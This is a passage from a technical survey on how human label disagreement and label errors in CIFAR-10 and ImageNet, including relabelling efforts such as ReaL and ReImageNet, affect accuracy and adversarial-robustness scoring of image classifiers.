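The method needs about 8.5 times fewer people than CIFAR-10H, but each answer takes much longer, with a median of 32 seconds against 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote on the same pictures. Six people therefore spend about 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 voters spend about 92. Prolific workers earned at least $8 an hour, so the cost per picture was also slightly higher, at around 43 cents. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no advantage when measured by total working time. They expect it to be most useful where people are hard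 to recruit, for instance when only doctors can label the pictures.

The two collections agree moderately well on which pictures are uncertain, with a correlation of 0.596 between their entropies (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Some difference is expected, because six people can't fully reproduce the votes of 51 and because one collection records first choices while the other records doubts. The CIFAR-10S instructions also asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so some of the numbers may be forecasts of a vote instead of reports of a person's own uncertainty.

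The two papers evidently measure entropy on different scales. Collins and colleagues describe their 886 pictures as those with an entropy of at least 0.25, yet Battleday and colleagues count about 1,200 pictures with an entropy above 0.64. Researchers may use different logarithm bases, smooth the votes or divide by the maximum, so a cut-off is only meaningful together with the formula used to calculate the entropy.

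The probabilities people give also call for caution. Collins and colleagues note that one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that people often find it hard to state accurate probabilities, and that a tester may still need several people per picture.

### Digits, faces and ImageNet

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", rather than give numbers, for each of the ten digits that a picture might show. Survey research suggests that when people are given a list and asked to tick everything that applies, which would be quicker, they tend to pick the first plausible option and neglect the rest. To make a soft label, the researchers divided each person's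 probability among the digits that the person hadn't rejected, then averaged the results. In one version, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes".

Some of the pictures came from MNIST and others from a synthetic set of deliberately ambiguous digits. The researchers chose both sets of pictures to include many difficult cases. People were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST pictures but only 19% of the synthetic ones. Only six people judged each MNIST picture, while 51 judged each CIFAR-10 photograph. Six people are more likely to agree by chance, so the lower unanimity rate for CIFAR-10, 34%, doesn't show that people find its photographs less clear than difficult digits.

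FER+ is a larger collection, with 35,709 small greyscale pictures of faces. The raters chose one of eight labels for each face, such as happiness, fear or contempt. Some pictures have ten ratings, but others have only three. With three raters, a label's share can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, so it measures disagreement very roughly. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) studies both FER+ and CIFAR-10H, and treats CIFAR-10H as the objective task.

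| Collection | Pictures | People per picture | Answer from each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | 47 to 63 | one of ten classes |
| CIFAR-10S | 1,000 of the same photographs, mostly disputed | about 6 | probabilities for one or two classes, and the classes ruled out |
| FER+ | 35,709 faces | 3 to 10 | one of eight expressions |
| MNIST and synthetic digits | 5,529 digits | about 6 | yes, no or unsure for each digit |

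The procedures behind CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S don't carry over easily to ImageNet, mainly because it has so many classes. Nobody can search through 1,000 class names in two seconds, and Collins and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone ticking every impossible class when there are hundreds or thousands. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 51 votes on each of the 50,000 validation images would cost about $19,000 at CIFAR-10H's rate of pay. Asking whether one proposed label fits is easier. This gives a separate share of "yes" answers for each label, and the shares needn't add up to 100%, since everyone may say "yes" to both "ant" and "ladybug". Studies that relabel ImageNet have mostly aimed for label sets instead of distributions.

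### Telling ambiguity from error

People may disagree about an image for good reasons or out of carelessness, and a split vote doesn't show which. In their work on pictures with yes-or-no votes, Parrish and colleagues trace ambiguity to how a picture depicts its subject, the raters' backgrounds and the definition of the task.

Even a few careless votes can prevent a unanimous result. If every picture were perfectly clear and each vote had a 2% chance of being a slip, all 51 votes would agree on only 36% of the pictures, which is close to the 34% in CIFAR-10H. So one or two stray votes are not evidence that a picture is ambiguous. Larger minorities are stronger evidence of ambiguity, because at the same rate of slips, five or more stray votes would occur on fewer than one clear picture in 250, and they would rarely all fall on the same class. Of the fifty people who labelled the van, the two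 who said "ship" may well have clicked on the wrong name, but the eighteen who said "automobile" almost certainly chose it deliberately.

This calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally common for everyone, but people's accuracy in CIFAR-10H ranged from 71% to 100%. Older statistical models of crowd labelling allow for such differences. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes them as estimating a hidden true label for each picture together with each person's reliability. For the van, such a model would assume that either "truck" or "automobile" was a mistake. A tester could instead estimate people's reliability from undisputed pictures and use it to weight their votes on disputed ones.

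Unclear class names cause disagreement that better instructions can reduce. People may see the same thing and disagree about whether a painted bird counts as a bird. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, an artistic picture of a bird got no clear majority in one task and a clear "yes" in another. Brown and colleagues told their judges in advance that toys, paintings and cartoons count. If people disagree less after reading such a definition, the unclear class name was probably the cause. But detailed instructions can also impose an answer, and Pavlovic and colleagues gave no examples of well-expressed uncertainty for fear of steering people.

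If a sharper version of the photograph exists, it is easy to test whether low resolution causes the disagreement. If people agree about the sharp version, the thumbnail had lost the details they needed. For a test on CIFAR-10, I would still count this as real ambiguity, because the classifier receives the same thumbnail.

A high rate of "unsure" answers is good evidence that a picture is difficult, since someone who clicks carelessly has no reason to report doubt. A low rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because confident people can also disagree for good reasons. Pavlovic and colleagues attribute one split vote to annotator noise because nobody had chosen "unsure"; on another picture, four of six people were unsure. But *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that people often stayed confident about contested cases when judging whether a statement followed from a text or an image.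 Similarly, someone who thinks that all vans are trucks will feel no doubt about the van.

Asking each person twice would help separate individual uncertainty from firm disagreement between people, which can produce identical votes. Suppose a picture divides fifty people evenly between "cat" and "dog". If everyone is unsure and picks at random, about half of them will change their answer the second time. If 25 people firmly see a cat and the other 25 firmly see a dog, hardly anyone will change their answer. People who clicked the wrong answer by accident should mostly correct it the second time. Someone could still give the same wrong answer twice, for instance if they don't know what a class name means.

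CIFAR-10H can't be used to check whether people give the same answer twice, because the votes on each picture come from different people. Collins and colleagues showed each person two of the pictures twice and found no significant change in the answers. This suggests that many people's opinions are stable, so the disagreement is largely between people. But the session had only 27 pictures, and people may have remembered their earlier answers. Repeating the pictures after several days would give more convincing evidence.

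Expert estimates offer another check on the crowd's votes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that an object in a photograph belonged to a given class. Their averages were typically 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for incorrect labels. These averages support the rough order of the crowd's votes, but they can't confirm a precise share such as the van's 36%, particularly because the experts hedged even on clear cases.

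### Using votes on clean thumbnails for other pictures

A tester can use the votes in CIFAR-10H to see which rival answers people gave before an attack, such as "automobile" for the van, but not how many people would give those answers afterwards. If an image shows a very clear frog, it may be reasonable to assume that a small change to the image won't affect people's answers. But if the votes are split 55–40, even a small shift in opinion can change which answer is more common. The old votes are therefore least reliable for images that people disagree about, which are the ones where testers most need them.

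Votes on thumbnails probably exaggerate how much people would disagree about the same objects in full-size photographs. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people make so few errors on sharp pictures with clearly separate classes that a few votes would reveal little. Battleday and colleagues compare low resolution to removing information and adding noise.

People can also disagree about full-size photographs for reasons that matter less in CIFAR-10, whose simple pictures usually show one object and whose ten classes hardly overlap. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects or fit several overlapping classes, and higher resolution won't settle which label people should choose. So a tester can't estimate disagreement about full-size photographs by adjusting the CIFAR-10H rate for resolution. Testers need to collect separate votes on those photographs, using a question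 that suits their classes.

### Replacing people with models

A trained classifier gives a probability for every class, so its output has the same form as a soft label and takes almost no effort to obtain. In the experiments so far, these probabilities only partly match people's votes.

Peterson and colleagues took eight networks already trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels and trained each further on 9,000 of the test pictures. They then compared each network's probabilities with people's votes on the remaining 1,000, rotating the pictures so that all were used in the comparison. They measured the match by cross-entropy, which is lowest when the probabilities equal the vote shares. It was between 0.42 and 0.65 when the further training used ordinary labels, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when it used human votes. Averaging the original eight networks gave 0.41, which is better than a typical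 single network but worse than a network trained on human votes.

Singh and colleagues tested whether classifiers are uncertain about the same pictures as people. On their 1,103 pictures, the correlation between the classifier's entropy and the voters' entropy was 0.35 after training on each picture's most common label and 0.49 after training on the full distributions of votes. Even the classifier with the higher correlation would often be a poor indicator of which pictures people disagree about.

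The synthetic digits in the study by Pavlovic and colleagues came with soft labels generated by a model. When people labelled the digits, their most common answer differed from the model's for about a third of the pictures. A network trained on the generated labels was about as confident on digits that made people unsure as on the others. The rank correlation between its confidence and the share of people who were unsure was −0.09, compared with −0.68 for a network trained on the human soft labels. The second network had the advantage of learning from the same people's answers. Still, the generated labels evidently contained very little information about which digits make people unsure. The study tested only one way of generating labels, and there may be better ones.

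*In the Eye of the Beholder* reports that the uncertainty of models that handle both language and images only weakly follows people's uncertainty. It also reports that these models match the distribution of human judgments less closely when the evidence is an image than when it is a text. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models that label text partly reproduced human disagreement, with results that varied by model.

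Models could still help decide which pictures people should look at first, which would save money if 30% of the pictures account for most of the uncertainty. But this could miss pictures that the models give the same label and people don't, because the models' answers would give testers no reason to ask for a vote. A tester could estimate how common these are by also sending people a random sample of the pictures on which the models agree.

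When an attacker changes a picture to mislead a classifier, the change may also mislead the model that supplies the labels. The tester would then be scoring the classifier's mistakes against labels that are themselves wrong.

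## Finding images with several correct labels or none

ImageNet's makers chose each photograph's label before anyone looked at it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how they took class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and entered each name into several search engines. A photograph that turned up in the search for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet. Paid workers, instructed to ignore any other objects, then ticked the search results that contained a whippet. This was the same yes-or-no check that admitted a school bus as a "passenger car". The makers kept a photograph if a convincing majority of workers ticked it.

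The search query therefore decided whether a picture of a dog on a sofa was labeled "dog" or "sofa". Duplicate photographs in the dataset show how arbitrary this can be. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 of the 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers use for testing, have pixel-identical copies in the training set, all with a different label. They could check the training labels of 331 copies against the labels that reviewers had accepted for the same picture, and 219 matched one of them.

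The yes-or-no question also let near-synonymous classes through. Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same question about many possible labels for each of 10,000 validation photographs, with nine workers per photograph. For nearly 40% of the photographs, some other label got at least as many yes answers as the stored one. Workers who saw the competing labels side by side accepted far fewer. The instructions were sometimes at fault, as with "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", whose Wikipedia links overlapped. For several such pairs, none of the classifiers in the study did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. A classifier that can only guess between "laptop" and "notebook" presumably gives them similar scores, so an attacker could swap them with a very small change to the image, and AutoAttack would count the swap as a success.

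### Letting models propose the labels

Checking a photograph against 1,000 classes is impractical for a person, so finding all its correct labels requires a shortlist. The 2020 studies all built their shortlists from image classifiers' suggestions, but they differed in how many suggestions they used and who judged them.

Beyer and colleagues called their new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They began with 19 models and asked five computer-vision experts to label 256 photographs by choosing from the models' suggestions. Six of the models together supplied 97.1% of the labels the experts accepted, so the researchers used only those six for the full validation set. If all six agreed with the stored label, as they did for 25,111 photographs, the researchers kept it without further checks. For the others, five crowd workers answered yes, no or maybe to each suggestion, and the researchers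 used a statistical model of the workers' reliability to turn the answers into a list of labels. In the end, 46,837 photographs had at least one label and 3,163 had none.

Both shortcuts probably make the lists too short. The 97.1% is a share of the labels that the 19 models predicted, so it excludes objects that none of them predicted. If six models all predict "ant", they may all have missed the ladybug.

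Tsipras and colleagues considered more possible labels for each photograph but studied fewer photographs. They pooled the top five answers of ten models with the stored label, which gave about 14 possible labels per photograph, and used the workers' ticks to cut these down to a handful. Where a rival label remained plausible, nine workers saw the remaining labels together and chose one for each distinct object and one for the main object. The workers found at least two objects in 2,156 of the 10,000 photographs. In 650 of those, most workers thought that the stored label did not describe the main object. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often also show much of the military uniform below it, which has its own class.

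Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues judged the labels themselves in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), because crowd workers can't tell 24 breeds of terrier apart. Three of them spent three months reviewing every top answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 photographs, about half of them from the validation set. They accepted synonyms and broader classes, so an African elephant with tusks could also be labeled a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with visible tusks. They counted 18.2% of the validation photographs as having more than one correct label.

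They couldn't settle some cases, such as a shore that might belong to a lake or to the sea. The usual scoring rule for their labels, described in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), counts an unclear answer as correct and leaves out photographs with a problematic label. "Seashore" is therefore scored as correct for that picture, just as "ladybug" is for the picture with two insects, although the water can't be both a lake and the sea.

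These lists were also incomplete. Five of the researchers later classified 2,000 of the photographs from scratch, choosing from all 1,000 classes. After reviewing their answers and the models' answers, the group added labels to 531 of the photographs.

Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large 2022 model made on the 20,000 validation photographs with labels from Shankar and colleagues. The panel threw out 298 of them because the model's answer was correct or unclear, or because the original label was at fault. One disputed answer was "bagel" for a picture of unbaked bagels labelled "dough". Another was "taxi" for a yellow car, which the panel confirmed by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes would look obviously wrong to most people, so problems with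 the labels don't explain all of the model's errors.

The model gave 221 answers that no earlier model had given for the same image, and in 140 of these cases the panel either accepted the answer or found the old label wrong. A list built from models' answers to clean images will lack some correct labels because no model has proposed them yet. An attack pushes a classifier towards answers it wouldn't otherwise give. Most will be wrong, but some may be correct labels that nobody has reviewed, and the tester would score those as errors.

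Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them. Vasudevan and colleagues cite the resulting error rate for ImageNet as 5.83%. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, found class names that don't match the pictures. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. They also found that the corrected labels from earlier studies often contradict one another, and some of them then decided to start over.

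### ReImageNet

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and called the result ReImageNet. They hired and trained seven non-expert annotators and gave each of them groups of related classes instead of all 1,000 at once. The 97 groups ranged from single classes to the 59 kinds of bird. Before labelling, an annotator looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a definition that fitted them. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the grain-bearing tip of a cereal plant, but almost all the pictures in that class showed corn.

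The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it every label that fitted, such as "cardigan" and "wool" for a woollen cardigan. A detector suggested up to five boxes per picture, and another model listed its 20 most likely classes with example photographs, but the annotators made the final choice. They could also mark an object "not sure" or say that a picture contained no ImageNet class. The researchers sometimes gave the same pictures to more than one annotator, without telling them, to compare the results.

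Volkov and colleagues expected to write the guidelines only once, but nearly every comparison turned up cases that the guidelines didn't cover. The biggest change concerned small objects. At first the annotators were supposed to label everything they could find, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person searched. The new rule was to label whatever stands out at first glance. A second round of checking, with suggestions from multimodal language models (systems such as GPT-5.4 that take pictures as well as text), is still under way. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes from it.

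Their counts sort the 50,000 photographs as follows.

| ImageNet classes in the picture | Stored label is correct | Stored label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 (57.4%) | 2,763 (5.5%) |
| Several | 15,279 (30.6%) | 1,387 (2.8%) |
| None | – | 1,886 (3.8%) |

The right-hand column adds up to the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect, and the middle row adds up to the 33.3% of images that are multi-label. Even before an attack, only 57% of the photographs can safely be scored by the inherited label. That figure is slightly too high, because ImageNet's "laptop" pictures can be counted in the top left cell although "notebook" would be just as correct.

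The 3.8% without a class differ from the 3,163 photographs (6.3%) that ReaL left without a label. A ReaL photograph could have no label because the workers didn't agree on one. The ReImageNet annotators had to decide that no class was present, and were supposed to choose "not sure" if they had any doubt. No answer is correct for the 1,886 ReImageNet pictures without a class, so a tester can learn little about a classifier from its output on either the clean or the attacked version.

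A viewer can't verify some of the corrected labels from the image alone. One photograph that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A tester who shows an attacked version of the picture to ordinary people shouldn't expect them to confirm either label.

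The ReImageNet labels call for some caution. All seven annotators come from Europe and had to look up some objects online, and a wrong definition affects every picture with that class. The models' suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. In an earlier case study on difficult pictures, when the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. These changes may have corrected real mistakes, but the annotators may also have accepted some answers just because they seemed plausible.

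### Why the multi-label rates differ so much

Volkov and colleagues compare their multi-label rate with those of four earlier studies. The rates range from 11.0% to 33.3%, although all five studies drew from the same set of 50,000 images.

| Study | Multi-label images | Rate | Who proposed the labels | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller | 597 of 5,440 | 11.0% | an algorithm that looks for wrong labels | crowd workers |
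| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 7,443 of 50,000 | 14.9% | six models | five crowd workers per picture, for half of the pictures |
| Shankar and colleagues | 3,657 of 20,000 | 18.3% | 72 models, top answer only | three of the researchers |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 2,156 of 10,000 | 21.6% | ten models, top five answers | nine crowd workers per picture |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 16,666 of 50,000 | 33.3% | the annotators, with models' suggestions | seven trained annotators |

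The 11.0% isn't really comparable with the other rates, because it comes from 5,440 photographs that the algorithm had flagged as suspicious, and there is no reason to expect them to be typical of ImageNet. ReaL's rate is low largely because half of the photographs kept their single label without anyone looking at them. About 30% of the 24,889 that people did examine have several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's rate. But the models had disagreed on those photographs, so the rate for the other half would probably be lower.

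The remaining differences mostly follow from how a second label could get onto the list. Shankar and colleagues required at least one model to give the label as its top answer, which rarely happens for a phone at the edge of a desk. Tsipras and colleagues took the top five answers, which makes the phone more likely to be listed. The ReImageNet annotators could draw a box around the phone even if no model had suggested it.

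The rate of multi-label images also depends on how small an object can be and still get a label. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to labelling everything at first. Their labels still include a minivan and a car wheel that are visible only by zooming in on a photograph of a hot-air balloon. The rate might fall if the second round of checking removed such objects, though the annotators are also adding objects they had missed. The studies also define multi-label images differently. Tsipras and colleagues allowed only one label per object, so a woollen cardigan on its own got one label. In ReImageNet it gets two, and 912 of the 16,666 multi-label images are like this, with no second separately labelled object.

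None of the studies varied one of these choices while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how many percentage points each accounts for. The share of photographs whose stored label is missing from the new list varies even more. If pictures with an empty list are included, the counts from Volkov and colleagues give 4.5% for Shankar and colleagues, 12.1% for ReImageNet, 15.4% for ReaL and 18.0% for Tsipras and colleagues. The lowest rate comes from researchers who knew the classes well, and the highest from crowd workers who had to pick one label per object and often can't recognise a breed. A tester who uses one of these label sets should therefore say which one.

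### How the new labels change accuracy

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models twice on the 48,114 photographs that contain an ImageNet class. They first counted only the stored label as correct. They then counted any label that was in the ReImageNet set or equivalent to one in it. The last column below, calculated from their figures, covers the 4,150 of these photographs whose stored label is wrong.

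| Model | Stored labels | New labels | Change in points | Correct where the stored label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 45% |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 | 41% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 34% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 34% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 35% |
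| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 34% |

The three models at the top are multimodal language models. SigLIP learned from pictures and their captions. The last three are supervised, meaning they learned to predict ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same searches as the validation labels. A supervised model can therefore learn which of several objects the searcher was probably looking for. DINOv3 did not learn to predict these labels. Volkov and colleagues used it only to find the labelled pictures most similar to each photograph, and took the answer from those pictures' labels. If those pictures came from ImageNet's training set, as seems likely, its answers also reflect the same searches.

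Beyer and colleagues showed that models can learn which of several correct labels a dataset is likely to store. If a picture has $k$ correct labels, a model that picks one of them at random matches the stored label with probability $1/k$. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so such a model would match the stored label only 29.9% of the time, whereas two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time.

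A model that already gives the expected label gains little when more labels are accepted, and it loses points where the expected label was wrong. EVA-02's score hardly changes, but the figures imply that it gained credit for about 1,400 of the 4,150 photographs with wrong labels and lost credit for at least 1,370 on which it had given the same wrong label as ImageNet. GPT-5.4 is much less accurate overall but gives the new label more often than EVA-02 on the photographs with wrong labels.

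Learning ImageNet's quirks probably explains most of the gap between the groups, but it may not explain all of it. The annotators saw suggestions from multimodal language models during the second round, and if these swayed them, the new labels would favour that kind of model. Supervised models also sometimes gain more. On the ReaL labels, the older ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 82.9%, partly because the count left out the 3,163 photographs without a label.

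It is less clear whether the new labels change which model ranks highest. Shankar and colleagues found that accuracy on the stored labels and on their label sets rose almost in step across 72 models, with few changes in rank. But among strong models, gains on the stored labels seem to come with smaller gains on the new ones. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, each extra point on the stored labels went with 0.86 extra points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models and 0.51 among the stronger half. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a similar figure, 0.58, for 57 strong models on ImageNetV2, a newer test set modeled on the original.

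These scores are all for clean images. A label set could matter more under attack, because an attack tends to push a classifier towards whichever other class already scores high. Beyer and colleagues found that models' second and third answers are correct far more often than chance, though less often than their first. So when a picture contains several objects, the easiest way for an attacker to change the answer may well be to make the classifier name another object in the picture. The relabelling studies didn't attack any classifiers, so they can't show how often this happens.

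### Attacking the picture of a computer mouse

One ImageNet photograph has the stored label "computer mouse". ReImageNet gives it eight labels: computer mouse, computer keyboard, space bar, desk, cellular telephone, sweatshirt, T-shirt and window shade. Suppose a classifier answers "computer mouse" for the clean image, and an attack changes this answer without changing the image in a way people would notice.

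| Answer after the attack | Scored by the stored label | Scored by the label set |
|---|---|---|
| computer keyboard | error | correct |
| desk | error | correct |
| space bar | error | correct, because the annotators label a part as well as the whole |
| window shade | error | correct |
| typewriter keyboard | error | error, though an understandable one |
| desktop computer | error | error |
| goldfish | error | error |

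A label set lists what is in the picture, so "desktop computer" isn't correct just because it fits an office scene. Vasudevan and colleagues judged the same answer for a similar photograph labeled mouse, desk, monitor and screen. They ruled it a mistake because the surroundings suggested a desktop computer but there was none in the picture.

Scoring by the label set also changes which images the test attacks. If the classifier had answered "desk" for the clean image, a test that uses the stored label would have marked the answer wrong without attacking the image. With the label set, the answer is correct, so the classifier fails only if an attack succeeds.

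The attack also has to change. AutoAttack stops once the classifier no longer answers "computer mouse", so it may stop at "computer keyboard" even though a little more searching would have produced "goldfish". A tester who takes the finished attacks and counts every answer in the set as correct will overestimate the classifier's robustness. The search has to continue until the answer is outside the set, so a wrong class must score higher than all eight correct ones. That is usually harder, so part of any rise in robust accuracy comes from the attacker's harder task.

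This makes the score depend on how thorough the annotators were. If they had listed only the mouse, the keyboard and the desk, the attacker could have won by getting the model to answer "window shade". On clean images, longer lists don't seem to make the task much easier. EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of the photographs with one label and 92.3% of those with six or more. The difference is probably small because pictures with many objects are also more confusing. Whether the same holds under attack is an open question.

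A tester who wants each image to have a single correct label can crop the image. Volkov and colleagues used their boxes to make 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object, with as much of the surroundings as possible. If an attack changes a model's answer on such a crop of the mouse, the keyboard next to it can't justify the new answer, because the crop leaves it out. The crops are harder than whole photographs even without an attack, and the supervised models scored 12 to 14 points lower on them.

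### What a label set leaves out

A label set has no weights, so the set for the mouse picture doesn't show that far more people would probably name the mouse or the keyboard than the window shade. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from the mouse to the shade, a tester using the label set will count both answers as correct. With the human label distribution, based on fifty people who each named one thing in the picture, the tester would see that the classifier had moved from a common answer to a rare one.

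ReImageNet has a rough substitute for such weights. Its annotators could mark an object as "dominant" if a person would notice it immediately, whatever its size. But only 668 of the 16,666 multi-label images contain an object marked this way, and the mark records the annotator's judgment rather than a count of what many people noticed.

A label set also doesn't record what share of people would choose each label. Suppose that people divide evenly between "lakeshore" and "seashore" for one photograph, while for another 95% say "lakeshore" and 5% say "seashore". If the judges accept both labels in both cases, the two sets are identical. An attack that changes the classifier's answer from "lakeshore" to "seashore" then counts as harmless for either photograph, even though in the second it replaces the answer that 95% of people give with one that only 5% give.

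Researchers already collect some of this information and then discard it. ReaL's workers could answer "maybe", but the five answers about each label were reduced to a yes or no. Tsipras and colleagues calculated, separately for each label, the share of workers who ticked it. Such shares would let a tester distinguish a label that everyone accepts from one that only half accept. They would still be crude, since they rest on at most nine people per label and on the yes-or-no question that led so many workers to accept the wrong breed of dog.

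## Screening test images before the attack

In an attack test, some images are likely to count as failures for any classifier. When people disagree about an image, the classifier may give two classes nearly equal scores, so a small change can reverse their order. If the stored label is wrong, a classifier that recognises the object is marked wrong before the attack begins. Disputed and mislabelled images therefore tend to be more common among the failures than in the test set as a whole.

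Suppose that 10% of the test images are disputed, and that attacks succeed on 60% of those but on only 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 images, the attacker succeeds on 60 of the 100 disputed ones and on 180 of the 900 others. Disputed images then make up 60 of 240 successes, or 25%. In general, if a share $d$ of the images is disputed and the success rates are $a$ for these and $b$ for the others, the disputed share of the successes is

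$$\frac{da}{da + (1-d)b}.$$

This share grows if a better classifier improves mainly on the clear images. If attacks succeeded on 40% of disputed images and 5% of clear ones, disputed images would make up 47% of the successes. Removing the disputed images changes robust accuracy less. In the first example, it is 76% on all images and 80% without the disputed ones, assuming the classifier was right about every image before the attack. So the selection effect does most harm when someone studies the failures to find out what is wrong with a classifier, or collects them into a new test.

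### Evidence from images that classifiers get wrong

A failure screen keeps an image only if a chosen group of classifiers gets it wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how strongly such screens favor images with wrong labels. Guo applied hundreds of them to the 50,000 unattacked photographs in the ImageNet validation set and used the ReImageNet labels from Volkov and colleagues to count how many of the kept photographs had a wrong stored label.

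| Classifiers that must fail | Share of photographs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 11.1% |
| one, a ResNet-50 | 24% | 28% |
| at least 50 of 66 | 11.5% | 42% |
| all 66 | 3.8% | 61% |

The arithmetic is the same as for disputed images. Guo's counts imply that the strictest screen keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter screen halves the number of photographs kept, the share with wrong labels is multiplied by about 1.4. The pattern also holds with the older ReaL labels, according to which 69% of the photographs that pass the strictest screen are wrongly labelled.

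Many of the remaining photographs, though correctly labelled, are also poor tests of recognition. Another 26% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers get wrong have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% have a correct label and show a single labelled object.

Wrong labels matter less for attack tests on CIFAR-10. The stored label differs from the most common human answer for 0.8% of its test images, or about 80. Even if the classifier trained by Bartoldson and colleagues failed on all of these under attack, they would make up 3% of its 2,629 failures. Disputed images could account for far more. About 1,200 test images have an entropy above 0.64, roughly that of a 65–35 split, and if the classifier failed on all of them, they would make up 46% of its failures. The true share is presumably much lower, although Zhang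 and Evans found that the images CIFAR-10 classifiers get wrong tend to have labels that are more doubtful.

Guo also measured disagreement directly on VQA v2, a test in which models answer questions about photographs. Ten people had answered each question, and Guo counted the official answer as disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of those that all six tested models got wrong. Language tests show a similar pattern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the examples that were easy for a model. Annotators agreed less on the remaining examples, especially when the model was strong.

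Questions that people write to fool a model don't always have more disputed answers. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA, a set of such questions, than in VQA v2, but found fewer (10.5%). This may be because AdVQA excludes questions that annotators judged invalid.

### Label errors in tests built from ImageNet

Two published test sets contain only images that a model misclassified. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and that annotators then selected because each clearly showed a single object. ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images from several collections. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, misclassified all 324 zoomed crops of each image.

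About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check the labels of those images against ReImageNet. The rest had no new labels. For these and for ImageNet-A, Guo used two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it.

Guo first tested the judges on ImageNet photographs with known answers. One set had 486 photographs that survived failure screens, half of them mislabelled. The judges caught 68% of the wrong labels in this set, and 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong. On 292 random photographs, they caught 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong. As a further check, a volunteer who hadn't seen the judges' answers labelled 200 images from ImageNet-A and 200 from the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet.

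| Images | Who checked the labels | Wrong labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | ReImageNet annotators | 32% | 31.2–33.7% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | two AI judges | 30.5% | 25.1–36.0% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | one volunteer | 41% | 33–48% |
| ImageNet-Hard, all | ReImageNet annotators and the volunteer | 36% | 32–40% |
| ImageNet-A | two AI judges | 4.0% | 2.5–5.5% |
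| ImageNet-A | one volunteer | 10% | 5–16% |

For the images from ImageNet, "wrong" means that none of the accepted answers in ImageNet-Hard is correct. The estimate for these images is the most reliable in the table because it covers 5,464 images and doesn't depend on the judges. The judges' figure for ImageNet-A is the least reliable, since they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer found there.

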